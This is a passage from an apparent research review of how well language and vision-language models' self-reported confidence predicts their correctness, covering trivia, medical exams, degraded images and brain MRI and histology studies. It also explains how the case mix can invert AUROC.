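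The theorem applies to entropy as well as text. For a fixed model and question, the entropy is the same in both worlds, so reading it out doesn't get around the proof. In the paper's formal model of a system that exports internal signals, a judge can separate truth from plausible fabrication, but only because of the built-in premise that the two leave different traces.

The second theorem covers replies that are impractical to check. Developers can instead train a model to state its confidence accurately on questions with known answers and hope that this carries over to other questions, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3 on arithmetic. Mason and Anand exclude that kind of training from their analysis.

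The paper's own result also counts against the claim that text carries no reliable signal. If 0.28 to 0.36 held on new questions, reversing the score would give 0.64 to 0.72, which is better than length and not far below entropy. A narrower claim still stands, that a fluent reply doesn't show whether a question has an answer when nobody can check.

### Trivia and medical exam questions

On ordinary trivia, stated confidence can rank answers very well. In a September preprint, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave its answer and its confidence in a single reply. After the researchers corrected the marking, the AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 questions each.

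Those values are rough estimates because they are based on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight from the other. Chance can't explain them, though, because Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of only about 0.02 and 0.03. The errors are this small because an AUROC close to 1 varies less between samples than one near 0.5.

A program had marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers wrong, but when Meyer and colleagues read them, they found that four were right and that one question, about where French fries come from, was open to dispute. In one case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the model had correctly said eight. When the model is sure of a right answer that the program marks wrong, it looks overconfident, so these mistakes lower AUROC. The researchers read only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers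 that the program accepted are still in the data as right ones.

The models' confidence also depended on the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its probability again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. The stated probability changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. They also asked each question three more times and counted how often the same answer came back. This count separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors, all three extra attempts repeated the mistake.

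A test of many older models on medical questions found much lower AUROCs. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, also a preprint, used 300 multiple-choice questions from a self-assessment exam for specialists. They tested 48 models between March and December 2024, asked each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and excluded four that omitted the rating too often. Among the remaining 44, AUROC ranged from 0.455 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.626 for GPT-o1 mini.

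Seven models were below one half, all of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. This is weak evidence of reversal. Llama-3.2-1B got about 31% of the questions right, which puts the standard error near 0.036, so the lowest of the 44 values is only 1.3 standard errors below one half. The small models' confidence scores were probably unrelated to correctness, and some of these models fell slightly below one half by chance.

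Average confidence ranged only from 7.99 to 9.58 out of 10, although accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%. In the six models that Naderi and colleagues examined more closely, confidence hardly fell on questions that human test-takers found difficult. The models saw only the text of the questions, so for the 138 that came with an image, they rated their confidence without seeing the image.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.600 on the exam, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.937 on the trivia. This gap may not all reflect progress between 2024 and 2026, because the questions changed along with the model. Trivia mostly depends on whether the model has a fact available, and a model may well produce different confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar names. An exam question about a patient offers several plausible treatments, and the model can recognise every term in it and still choose the wrong treatment.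 Measuring how much of the gap is due to progress would require testing the same models on both sets of questions.

### One hundred photographs of food

A researcher can make a question about a photograph harder without changing its wording, by degrading the image. Ferdous used 100 pictures of dishes, offered four possible names for each, and degraded the pictures in six ways: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt, and shrinking followed by re-enlargement. Each type of damage had three strengths, giving 19 conditions including the undamaged pictures.

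Most of the damage made little difference to Qwen2-VL-2B. The exception was the worst lighting, at 15% of the original brightness with added noise, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Average stated confidence fell by only 0.03, to 0.87.

Ferdous describes stated confidence as roughly at chance for ranking answers, and token probability as far better. The six conditions with the most errors give the clearest view:

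| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light, worst | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Glare, worst | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, middle | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Re-enlarged, worst | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare, middle | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur, worst | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Stated confidence ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 here, so it seems to have carried a little information. The standard error for a value near 0.5 with eight wrong answers is about 0.11, and none of these values suggests that stated confidence ranked wrong answers above right ones. Token probability was clearly better in most rows, reaching 0.92 or more in 13 of the 17 conditions that had any errors.

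In one condition, mild low light, the AUROC of stated confidence was below chance, at 0.39 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.43). This is weak evidence that the model was more confident when it was wrong, even though the interval excludes 0.5, because accuracy was 99% and the AUROC compares a single wrong answer with 99 right ones. The AUROC would be 0.39 if 77 right answers had the same confidence as the wrong one and 22 had lower confidence, since each tie counts as half a point and 38.5 divided by 99 is 0.39.

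Hanley and McNeil's formula, which Ferdous does not use, gives a standard error of 0.30 here. The 95% interval would then extend from below 0 to 0.98, so we can infer almost nothing about other mistakes from this result.

The published interval is narrow because it comes from bootstrapping a sample with only one wrong answer. About 37% of the resamples omit that answer, so their AUROC can't be computed. In the rest, every wrong answer is a copy of that one. The interval therefore reflects how the AUROC would vary with different right answers, but not with a different wrong one. With 77 right answers tied with the wrong one and 22 below it, this variation alone produces an interval of 0.35 to 0.43, the same interval Ferdous reports.

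Five other conditions also had one error each, and their AUROCs for stated confidence were 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 and 1.00. The two values of 1.00 came from JPEG conditions, and their intervals run from 1.00 to 1.00. Ferdous rightly warns against reading these as success, but also calls the difference between stated confidence and token probability robust in four conditions because the intervals don't overlap, even though each of the four has only one error. The evidence is better for the strongest motion blur and the strongest re-enlargement, which have seven or eight errors and intervals that also don't overlap.

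The advantage of token probability disappears in the worst lighting, where its AUROC is 0.62 (interval 0.48 to 0.75), against 0.68 (0.54 to 0.80) for stated confidence. This lighting is only one of the 19 conditions, but it accounts for 78 of the model's 143 errors. SmolVLM, for which Ferdous could measure only token probability, did no better in the same lighting, with 42% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54. A check on overall image quality would catch these pictures more easily than any confidence score from the model.

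Part of the constancy may come from the prompt. It contained a worked example that named a dish and gave "Confidence: 85", and the model wrote numbers close to 85 for nearly every picture. Ferdous tried two prompts without an example, but neither produced a usable confidence in five attempts. It is unknown whether a different example would have shifted the numbers, which the preprint lists as a limitation.

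### Larger and compressed models

Both models had about 2 billion parameters, so a larger one might state its confidence more usefully. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a second preprint dated a day after the first, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. To fit it on a small graphics card, Ferdous stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which is called quantization. The 2-billion-parameter model ran both ways. These are averages over the same kinds of damage:

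| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantization lowered the small model's accuracy by less than two points but made its token probabilities much worse at finding errors. This is plausible because rounding the parameters shifts all the probabilities slightly, which often changes the top answer's lead without changing which answer is on top. The small model also stopped following the format, and only 64% of its replies included a number. Its AUROC of 0.61 for stated confidence covers only those replies, so it doesn't show an improvement over 0.56.

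The larger model's stated confidence remained a weak guide to whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.60 or lower in eight of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of low light. Ferdous also concludes that the gap between stated confidence and token probability widens as models grow, but this depends on which version of the small model is used. With both models at 4 bits, the gap rises from 0.19 to 0.29, but quantization had already damaged the small model's token probabilities. At 16 bits, the small model's gap is 0.39. Testing the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would settle the question, but the study doesn't include that version.

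The larger model's token probabilities remained much more reliable in the dark. Ferdous set a probability threshold at which the model answered 90% of the undamaged pictures, then used the same threshold for the damaged ones. In the worst lighting, the model answered 39% of the pictures and got all of those right. The quantized small model, with its threshold set the same way, gave wrong answers that passed the threshold on 12% of all pictures under the worst glare.

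In the worst lighting, the small model at 16 bits was right 22% of the time in the first preprint and 60% in the second. The second preprint counts a bare dish name as an answer even if the model leaves out the word "Answer:", which could explain part of the rise. But a more lenient rule can only add right answers, and accuracy in the other 18 conditions fell from 96% to 92%, so something else must have changed, perhaps the incorrect answer choices or the software. Ferdous doesn't discuss it. Until someone explains the difference, the finding that token probability fails in the dark is less secure than it appears in the first preprint.

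### Bigger models and harder images

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested a wider range of VLMs on harder material, including college-level questions, videos and mathematics with diagrams. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major language-technology conference. It reports calibration error for every model, which shows how inflated their stated confidence is. It doesn't report AUROC, which would show how well that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

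These are the results for some of the models on the college-level questions from MMMU-Pro. The last column, the sum of the first two, equals a model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average stated confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 78% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 86% |
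| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97% |
| InternVL3-78B | 55.1% | 0.387 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 88% |

From o1 down the table, accuracy drops by more than 30 points while confidence stays around 90%. Most of the difference in calibration between these models therefore comes from how often they are right. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has the worst calibration in the table, but Dang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.720 for its stated confidence on MMMU-Pro. The two tests differ in their details, but stated confidence can be far too high and still help rank right answers above wrong ones.

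OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are the exceptions. Xuan and colleagues suggest that they are better calibrated because they can work with the image while they reason. But there are only two such models, both from one company that hasn't published how it trained them, so other explanations are equally plausible. Even o3 had a calibration error of 0.242 on MathVista, one of the mathematics sets.

Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problem in two forms, for example a function as a graph and as a formula. On the mathematics problems, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. With images it solved 60.3% of the problems, so its average confidence was at most about 96%. The images were evidently harder for the model to use, but its stated confidence barely reflected the difficulty. Asking it to describe the image and rate that description before answering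 reduced its calibration error across all problem types from 0.431 to 0.365, which is still far too high to take its stated confidence literally.

Newer closed models have so far been tested only in small trials. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 pictures. The model gave specific reasons based on what was visible, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when the pictures were mildly degraded. In *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, Claude Haiku's stated confidence averaged 0.70 on its wrong answers to geometry problems with diagrams, compared with 0.94 for Pixtral-12B, which had nearly the same accuracy. Haiku's lower confidence is less misleading, but it would help to find errors only if its average on right answers were higher than 0.70.

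### Constant, weak and reversed numbers

A stated confidence that hardly ever changes can still have an AUROC above one half. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a preregistered test of small text-only models that stated the highest possible confidence for 87 to 97% of their answers. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and they were above one half only because of the few remaining answers. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and states less than full confidence only on ten of its 40 wrong answers, its AUROC is 0.625. A user can catch those ten errors without rejecting any right answers, but no threshold can separate the other 30 errors from the right answers. A better prompt might make the stated confidence vary more.

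Other models vary their stated confidence more, but it is still only weakly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than chance. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the AUROC of numerical stated confidence was between 0.51 and 0.68 on two sets of text questions, and that of token probability was between 0.62 and 0.80. A score this weak is still worth using when there is no other, which may be the case for a user who sees only the model's text output. It may also add information when combined with a better score.

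Reversal is the hardest of the three to establish, because the choice of questions can create it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. But the study's more than a thousand sessions all use the same three texts, which Lee chose because they go against the stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. When DeepSeek V4 had no information about the source, it attributed the 17-year-old's text to an adult in 90% of trials, and its average confidence across the three texts was 88%. A model that takes formal writing as a sign of age will be confident and wrong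 on these texts, though the same habit would have made it right if the 17-year-old had written the casual answer and the 45-year-old the formal one.

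## Medical images: how the mix of cases can reverse the sign

The choice of cases matters as much for medical images as it did for Lee's three texts. Suppose a VLM answering a yes-or-no question always states slightly more confidence in "yes, there is a tumor" than in "no". Its AUROC can be 0 on healthy people and about 0.7 on cancer patients, even though its confidence contains no information beyond which answer it chose.

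### Eight models and one question about tumors

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November, tested eight open-weight VLMs on 3,888 brain MRI slices, which are flat images cut from a three-dimensional scan. Each model was asked whether a slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality. It chose between two options, listed in random order, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

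The slices come from two public collections. BraTS 2024 supplied 1,206 slices from 150 patients scanned after treatment for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and IXI supplied 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. Experts had outlined the tumors in the patients' scans, and a slice counted as positive if the outlined area covered at least 25 square millimetres. Of the patients' slices, 840 were positive and 366 were negative. The volunteers' slices all counted as negative, although no expert had checked them one by one.

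The table shows each model's sensitivity (the share of positive slices on which it answered "yes") and specificity (the share of negative slices on which it answered "no"). The range in the last column covers the patients' positive slices, their negative slices and the volunteers.

| Model | Sensitivity, patients | Specificity, patients | Specificity, volunteers | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
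| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.423 | 0.615 | 0.957 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.198 | 0.872 | 0.707 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.042 | 0.984 | 0.837 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.619 | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.87–0.89 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.424 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.616 | 0.702 | 0.525 | 0.92–0.94 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.637 | 0.573 | 0.626 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.690 | 0.601 | 0.690 | 0.95–0.96 |

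None of the models is good at this task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never reports a tumor in a patient, while Gemma-3-4B reports one in most of the volunteers' slices. MedGemma-4B, which Google made by training Gemma-3-4B further on medical data, states an average confidence of 95% but misses more than half of the positive slices. Some of the apparent errors may come from the outlines, which experts drew using several kinds of scan. The experts included changes left by treatment, such as the cavity after surgery, and a single slice may not show everything they outlined.

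The researchers took their prompts from *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), an earlier audit that asked six of these models five different questions about brain MRI. The models' mean confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate of the six and also the most confident when wrong. As with Claude Haiku on geometry problems, a model's confidence on wrong answers means little without its confidence on right answers.

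On the newer study's tumor question, Gemma-4-12B's confidence, averaged over patients and volunteers, was 0.969 on right "yes" answers and 0.970 on wrong ones. On "no" answers it was 0.905, right or wrong. On average, confidence depended on which answer the model gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct.

Nobody has established why a "yes" gets the higher number, but work on text-only models offers one possible explanation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes a test in which a model answered a question, rated its confidence, and later chose between showing its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". When models used a scale of ten labelled levels, their ratings predicted this later choice better than they predicted correctness. The AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher in eight combinations of model and question set. Gemma-4-12B's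 0.97 might similarly reflect a readiness to stand by a reported finding, but the brain MRI study doesn't test this.

### Splitting the covariance by answer

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate what confidence owes to the choice of answer from what it owes to correctness. They use these quantities, all measured on the same set of slices:

- $c$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
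- $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- $q$ is the share of answers that are "yes".
- $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean confidence on "yes" and on "no" answers.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of "yes" answers that are right.
- NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of "no" answers that are right.

The covariance of confidence $c$ and correctness $z$ is $\text{Cov}(c,z) = E[cz] - E[c]\,E[z]$, where $E$ denotes the mean. It is positive if right answers have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations of $c$ and $z$ gives the correlation $\rho$, which has the same sign.

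Write $\text{Cov}_1$ for the covariance among the "yes" answers alone and $\text{Cov}_0$ for the covariance among the "no" answers. By the definition of covariance, the mean of $cz$ is $\text{Cov}_1 + \mu_1\text{PPV}$ among the "yes" answers and $\text{Cov}_0 + \mu_0\text{NPV}$ among the "no" answers. Weighting these by how common each answer is gives

$$E[cz] = q\,(\text{Cov}_1 + \mu_1\text{PPV}) + (1-q)\,(\text{Cov}_0 + \mu_0\text{NPV}).$$

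The product to subtract is

$$E[c]\,E[z] = \bigl(q\mu_1 + (1-q)\mu_0\bigr)\bigl(q\,\text{PPV} + (1-q)\,\text{NPV}\bigr).$$

After multiplying out and collecting terms, what remains is

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV}) + q\,\text{Cov}_1 + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}_0.$$

The part with the two differences is the answer term. It is positive if the answer the model states more confidently is also the one that is more often right in this population. It can be positive even if the model cannot detect its own mistakes. The other two parts, the within-answer terms, are positive if, among cases where the model gives the same answer, it states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

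The formula is an identity, so it applies to any score, including stated confidence, token probability and a probe's output. It also shows why healthy volunteers are a poor test of confidence. Every "yes" about them is wrong and every "no" is right, so correctness doesn't vary within either answer and both within-answer terms are zero. The sign of the correlation then depends only on which answer gets the higher average score, and is positive if that answer is "no".

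### Gemma-4-12B on volunteers and on patients

To see how much the answer term can do alone, suppose Gemma-4-12B states exactly 0.97 with every "yes" and 0.905 with every "no".

With a specificity of 0.525, the model answers "yes" on 47.5% of the volunteers' slices. Those answers are all wrong and all have the higher confidence, so every right answer scores below every wrong one and the AUROC is 0. The answer term is 0.475 × 0.525 × 0.065 × (0 − 1), or −0.016.

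For the patients, a sensitivity of 0.616 on 840 slices and a specificity of 0.702 on 366 give roughly these counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", confidence 0.97 | 517 | 109 |
| "No", confidence 0.905 | 257 | 323 |

There are 774 × 432 = 334,368 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 517 × 323 = 166,991 of them. The two tie when both are "yes" or both are "no", which happens in 139,364 pairs. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 236,673 divided by 334,368, or about 0.71. The answer term is now positive, at 0.519 × 0.481 × 0.065 × (0.826 − 0.443) = 0.006.

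We calculated both AUROCs ourselves; the preprint reports correlations. For Gemma-4-12B on the volunteers, the correlation was −0.821. It would have been −1 if the model had used only two confidence values, so its confidence does vary somewhat within each answer. With both populations pooled, the correlation was −0.461, and assuming two confidence values gives an AUROC of 0.21. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the confidence is inverted, although for the patients, correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

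The correlation changed sign between the two populations in all eight models. Among the patients, every model's "yes" answers were right more often than its "no" answers, while among the volunteers no model's were. The answer term therefore changes sign whichever answer a model is more confident in. Five models appear to be more confident in "yes", which makes their correlation negative on the volunteers. InternVL2.5-8B, Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B are more confident in "no", and their correlation is negative on the patients. The correlations for MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are close to zero, so their sign changes are weak evidence.

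The two populations differ in more than health. The patients' images show only the brain, because the makers of BraTS removed the skull and scalp, while the volunteers' images show the whole head. To isolate the mix of cases, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept to the patients and reweighted their slices so that the share of positive ones, $\pi$, ran from 0.10 to 0.90. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ held fixed, Bayes' rule gives

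$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,t}{(1-\pi)\,t + \pi(1-s)}.$$

If we again assume that Gemma-4-12B gives one confidence for "yes" and a lower one for "no", the same calculation gives the following values. We calculated the AUROCs ourselves.

| Share of positive slices | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
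| 0.10 | 19% | 94% | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 47% | 81% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 65% | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 83% | 44% | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 17% | 0.90 |

The model is the same in every row. The AUROC crosses one half when "yes" and "no" answers are equally reliable, which for this model happens when slightly under half of the slices are positive. The confidence would be strongly inverted in a clinic where most patients have no tumor, and quite good in one that follows up known tumors. Reversing the score would fix the ranking in the first clinic but invert it in the second. Tumors may also be easier to see in some clinics than in others, which would change the sensitivity and specificity that the table holds fixed.

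### What a threshold can keep

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also tested stated confidence as a rule for deferral. For each model, they tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices and recorded the highest coverage within an error budget. They chose the thresholds and measured the errors on the same slices, which favours the models, so a failure here is fairly strong evidence against the rule.

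No threshold met a budget of 5% for any of the eight models. At 10%, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices and the other models at most 2.5%. At 20%, the researchers compared the threshold with a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers or everything, whichever keeps the most slices within the budget:

| Model | Slices kept by a confidence threshold | Slices kept by the answer alone |
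|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0 | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.5% | 0 |
| The other three | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, accepting every "yes" (tumor) answer kept more slices than any confidence threshold did. The clearer case is MedGemma-4B, whose "yes" answers were right about 84% of the time and "no" answers only 38%. But it appears to be slightly more confident in "no", so a confidence threshold favours the less reliable answer.

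The rule that ignores confidence kept no slices for Qwen3.6-27B, which makes the model's confidence look better than it is. The rule failed because the model's "yes" answers were right 79.8% of the time, just short of the required 80%. A confidence threshold that dropped a few of those answers kept 57.8% of the slices, but a slightly lower accuracy requirement would have removed this advantage.

Gemma-4-12B's result at 10% is better evidence that stated confidence can contain useful information. It kept about 294 slices with at most 29 errors, while by our arithmetic the same number of "yes" answers chosen at random would have contained about 51 errors. So its most confident "yes" answers were more reliable than the rest, even though its right and wrong "yes" answers have nearly the same mean confidence. No model met the 5% budget. Every model's "yes" answers were wrong at least 14% of the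 time and its "no" answers at least 54%, so confidence would have had to pick out a much more accurate subset of one or the other.

Anyone who chose models by testing them on healthy volunteers would have approved the wrong ones. On the volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B stayed within a 5% budget without deferring any cases, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed within 20%, but only because both models rarely answer "yes". In the patients, they missed 58% and 96% of the positive slices, respectively.

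The models often missed small lesions, and their stated confidence also gave little warning of this. Sensitivity for lesions of 0.25 to 1 square centimetre ranged from 0.03 to 0.46 across models. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest, but its mean confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

Some of these failures could be due to debatable labels. As a partial check, the researchers kept only positive slices with at least 4 square centimetres of outlined tissue and negative slices with no outlined tissue within a centimetre. For the four models they tested this way, still no threshold met the 5% budget. With a 20% budget, GLM-4.6V-Flash went from keeping 2.5% of the slices to 56%. The share of its "yes" answers that were right had risen from 77% to just under 80%, so a threshold that dropped some of them could meet the budget. Small differences between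 models are not reliable, because the preprint reports no intervals for these coverages and the slices aren't independent, with about eight per patient.

### Nine tissue types and a nearly constant number

With two possible answers, a model that has a fixed confidence for each can look very good or very bad. A model that states the same confidence for everything has no answer term. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026), another preprint from November, reports that MedGemma-27b nearly does this. The researchers gave the model small patches of stained bowel tissue and asked which of nine types each showed, such as fat, smooth muscle or tumor. One set had 10,004 patches from 86 microscope slides, and an external set had 7,180 patches from 25 slides of other patients.

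MedGemma gave 96% of the patches the same confidence, 95%. Its AUROC was 0.499 on the first set and 0.528 on the external one. Gemma-3-27b, the general-purpose model it came from, used nine different values under the same prompt and reached 0.698 and 0.709. Gemma-3-27b was less accurate, with 35.5% of the first set right against MedGemma's 40.6%, and neither model is close to good enough to use.

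Splitting by answer works with nine possible answers as it does with two. Among patches given the same answer, Gemma-3's confidence helps to tell right from wrong, which Gemma-4-12B's mostly failed to do on brain scans. The AUROC of Gemma-3's confidence was 0.75 among patches it called smooth muscle, 0.85 among those it called debris, and 0.96 among those it called lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell.

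Sinhal and colleagues also compared confidence with a ranking that uses only the predicted tissue type. It puts first the patches whose predicted type was most often right on the first set. The table gives the accuracy of the patches the system keeps, averaged over all the shares it could defer:

| Model and set | Random order | Predicted type alone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, first set | 0.406 | 0.554 | 0.402 |
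| MedGemma, external set | 0.352 | 0.577 | 0.389 |
| Gemma-3, first set | 0.355 | 0.416 | 0.469 |
| Gemma-3, external set | 0.309 | 0.392 | 0.425 |

The values for predicted type on the first set are somewhat inflated because the ranking comes from the same patches. The comparison on the external set is fairer, and the order is the same. MedGemma's answer predicts its errors much better than its confidence does, while Gemma-3's confidence adds some information beyond its answer.

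MedGemma's token probabilities show that a score can rank right answers above wrong ones within each predicted tissue type and still fail when all the answers are ranked together. On a sample of 2,000 external patches, the probability of the predicted type had an AUROC of 0.904 among patches the model called background and 0.880 among those it called fat. But the probability was highest for smooth muscle, averaging 0.942. The model gave that answer for 57.5% of the patches and was right only 13% of the time. Its background and fat answers had lower probabilities, around 0.8, but were right 88% of the time. Ranking all the answers together put the smooth muscle errors at the top, so the score did worse than a random order. This reversal depends on only 25 slides, and Sinhal and colleagues warn that it could disappear if patches from the same slide are even moderately similar.

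### The model or the prompt

Sinhal and colleagues gave MedGemma other prompts, on 1,800 patches from each set, and found strong reason to doubt that medical training destroyed the model's ability to state its confidence. The comparison with Gemma-3 could suggest that it did, since both models answered the same prompt.

One of these prompts listed the tissue types alphabetically, asked for step-by-step reasoning and added rules for telling similar types apart. With this prompt, MedGemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.612 on the first set and 0.645 on the external one, after weighting the samples to match the full sets. Deferring by confidence raised accuracy about as much as it did for Gemma-3. The same prompt gave an AUROC of 0.620 on a different sample, so the result is probably not due to chance. With the original prompt and three lightly edited versions, the AUROC stayed between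 0.488 and 0.521.

With the restructured prompt, the model got only about 27% of the patches right, fewer than with any of the other four prompts. The prompt also changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. An AUROC of 0.61 could come from differences between predicted types, as in the two-value model of Gemma-4-12B, so it needs the same within-type check that Gemma-3 passed.

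One edited prompt told MedGemma to lower its confidence when a patch was ambiguous, but its average confidence barely changed, from 0.9518 to 0.9511. The model can state other values, though. When shown a plain grey image, it answered "background" with 100% confidence under all five prompts. Rewording the original prompt, with nothing else changed, produced AUROCs from 0.397 to 0.573, so a paraphrase alone can make the confidence look inverted.

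The researchers picked the original prompt because it gave the best classification score, averaged over the nine types, on 450 patches, and they looked at the confidence only afterwards. MedGemma's failure therefore reflects both the model and a prompt selected for classification. Gemma-3 answered only that prompt and might do worse with others. The service that ran the models didn't identify their exact versions, so the two may differ in more than medical training. A fair comparison would run known versions of both models on several prompts, including some chosen for the quality of the confidence.

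In the companion preprint *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) had MedGemma list the three most likely tissue types with a probability for each. The spread of those probabilities ranked its answers with an AUROC of 0.594 on the first set and 0.677 on the external one. The single stated number had an AUROC of 0.498 on the first set.

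Asking the model for probabilities on all nine types was much less successful. Accuracy on the first set fell from 38% to 22%, and in about 7% of replies the model named all nine types and gave each a probability of zero. The cause was apparently a closing instruction not to comment, reason or choose an answer. Removing that instruction recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy. Changing a prompt to get a better confidence score can therefore also change accuracy, so accuracy needs to be measured again.

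The best score in the companion study was the entropy over the five most likely tokens at the start of MedGemma's answer. When the model listed three types, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.717 on the first set and 0.709 on the external one. Token probabilities did poorly on the external set in the main study, but that study used a different prompt, which still affects results even with access to token probabilities. It also used a different formula, based on the probability of a single answer rather than the spread over several tokens.

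Evidence from text-only models is mixed on how common such sensitivity is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that when six models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that chat models state less confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's rather than their own.

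Other results suggest that small changes in wording matter less for larger models. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidences stated under two wordings on 100 text questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable when the scale or the wording changed, but less so for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Every model in the two medical studies is smaller than that.

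How well a model's stated confidence separates right from wrong answers also depends on the questions, even when the model stays the same. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026, *Just how sure are you?*) gave MedGemma-4B three sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.628 on the easiest set (70.5% correct), 0.533 on the middle set and 0.486 on the hardest (23.8% correct). Training the model on the easiest set to state better confidences raised the AUROC there to 0.926, but to only 0.640 on the middle set and 0.514 on the hardest. On the hardest set, none of the methods they tried separated right from wrong answers.

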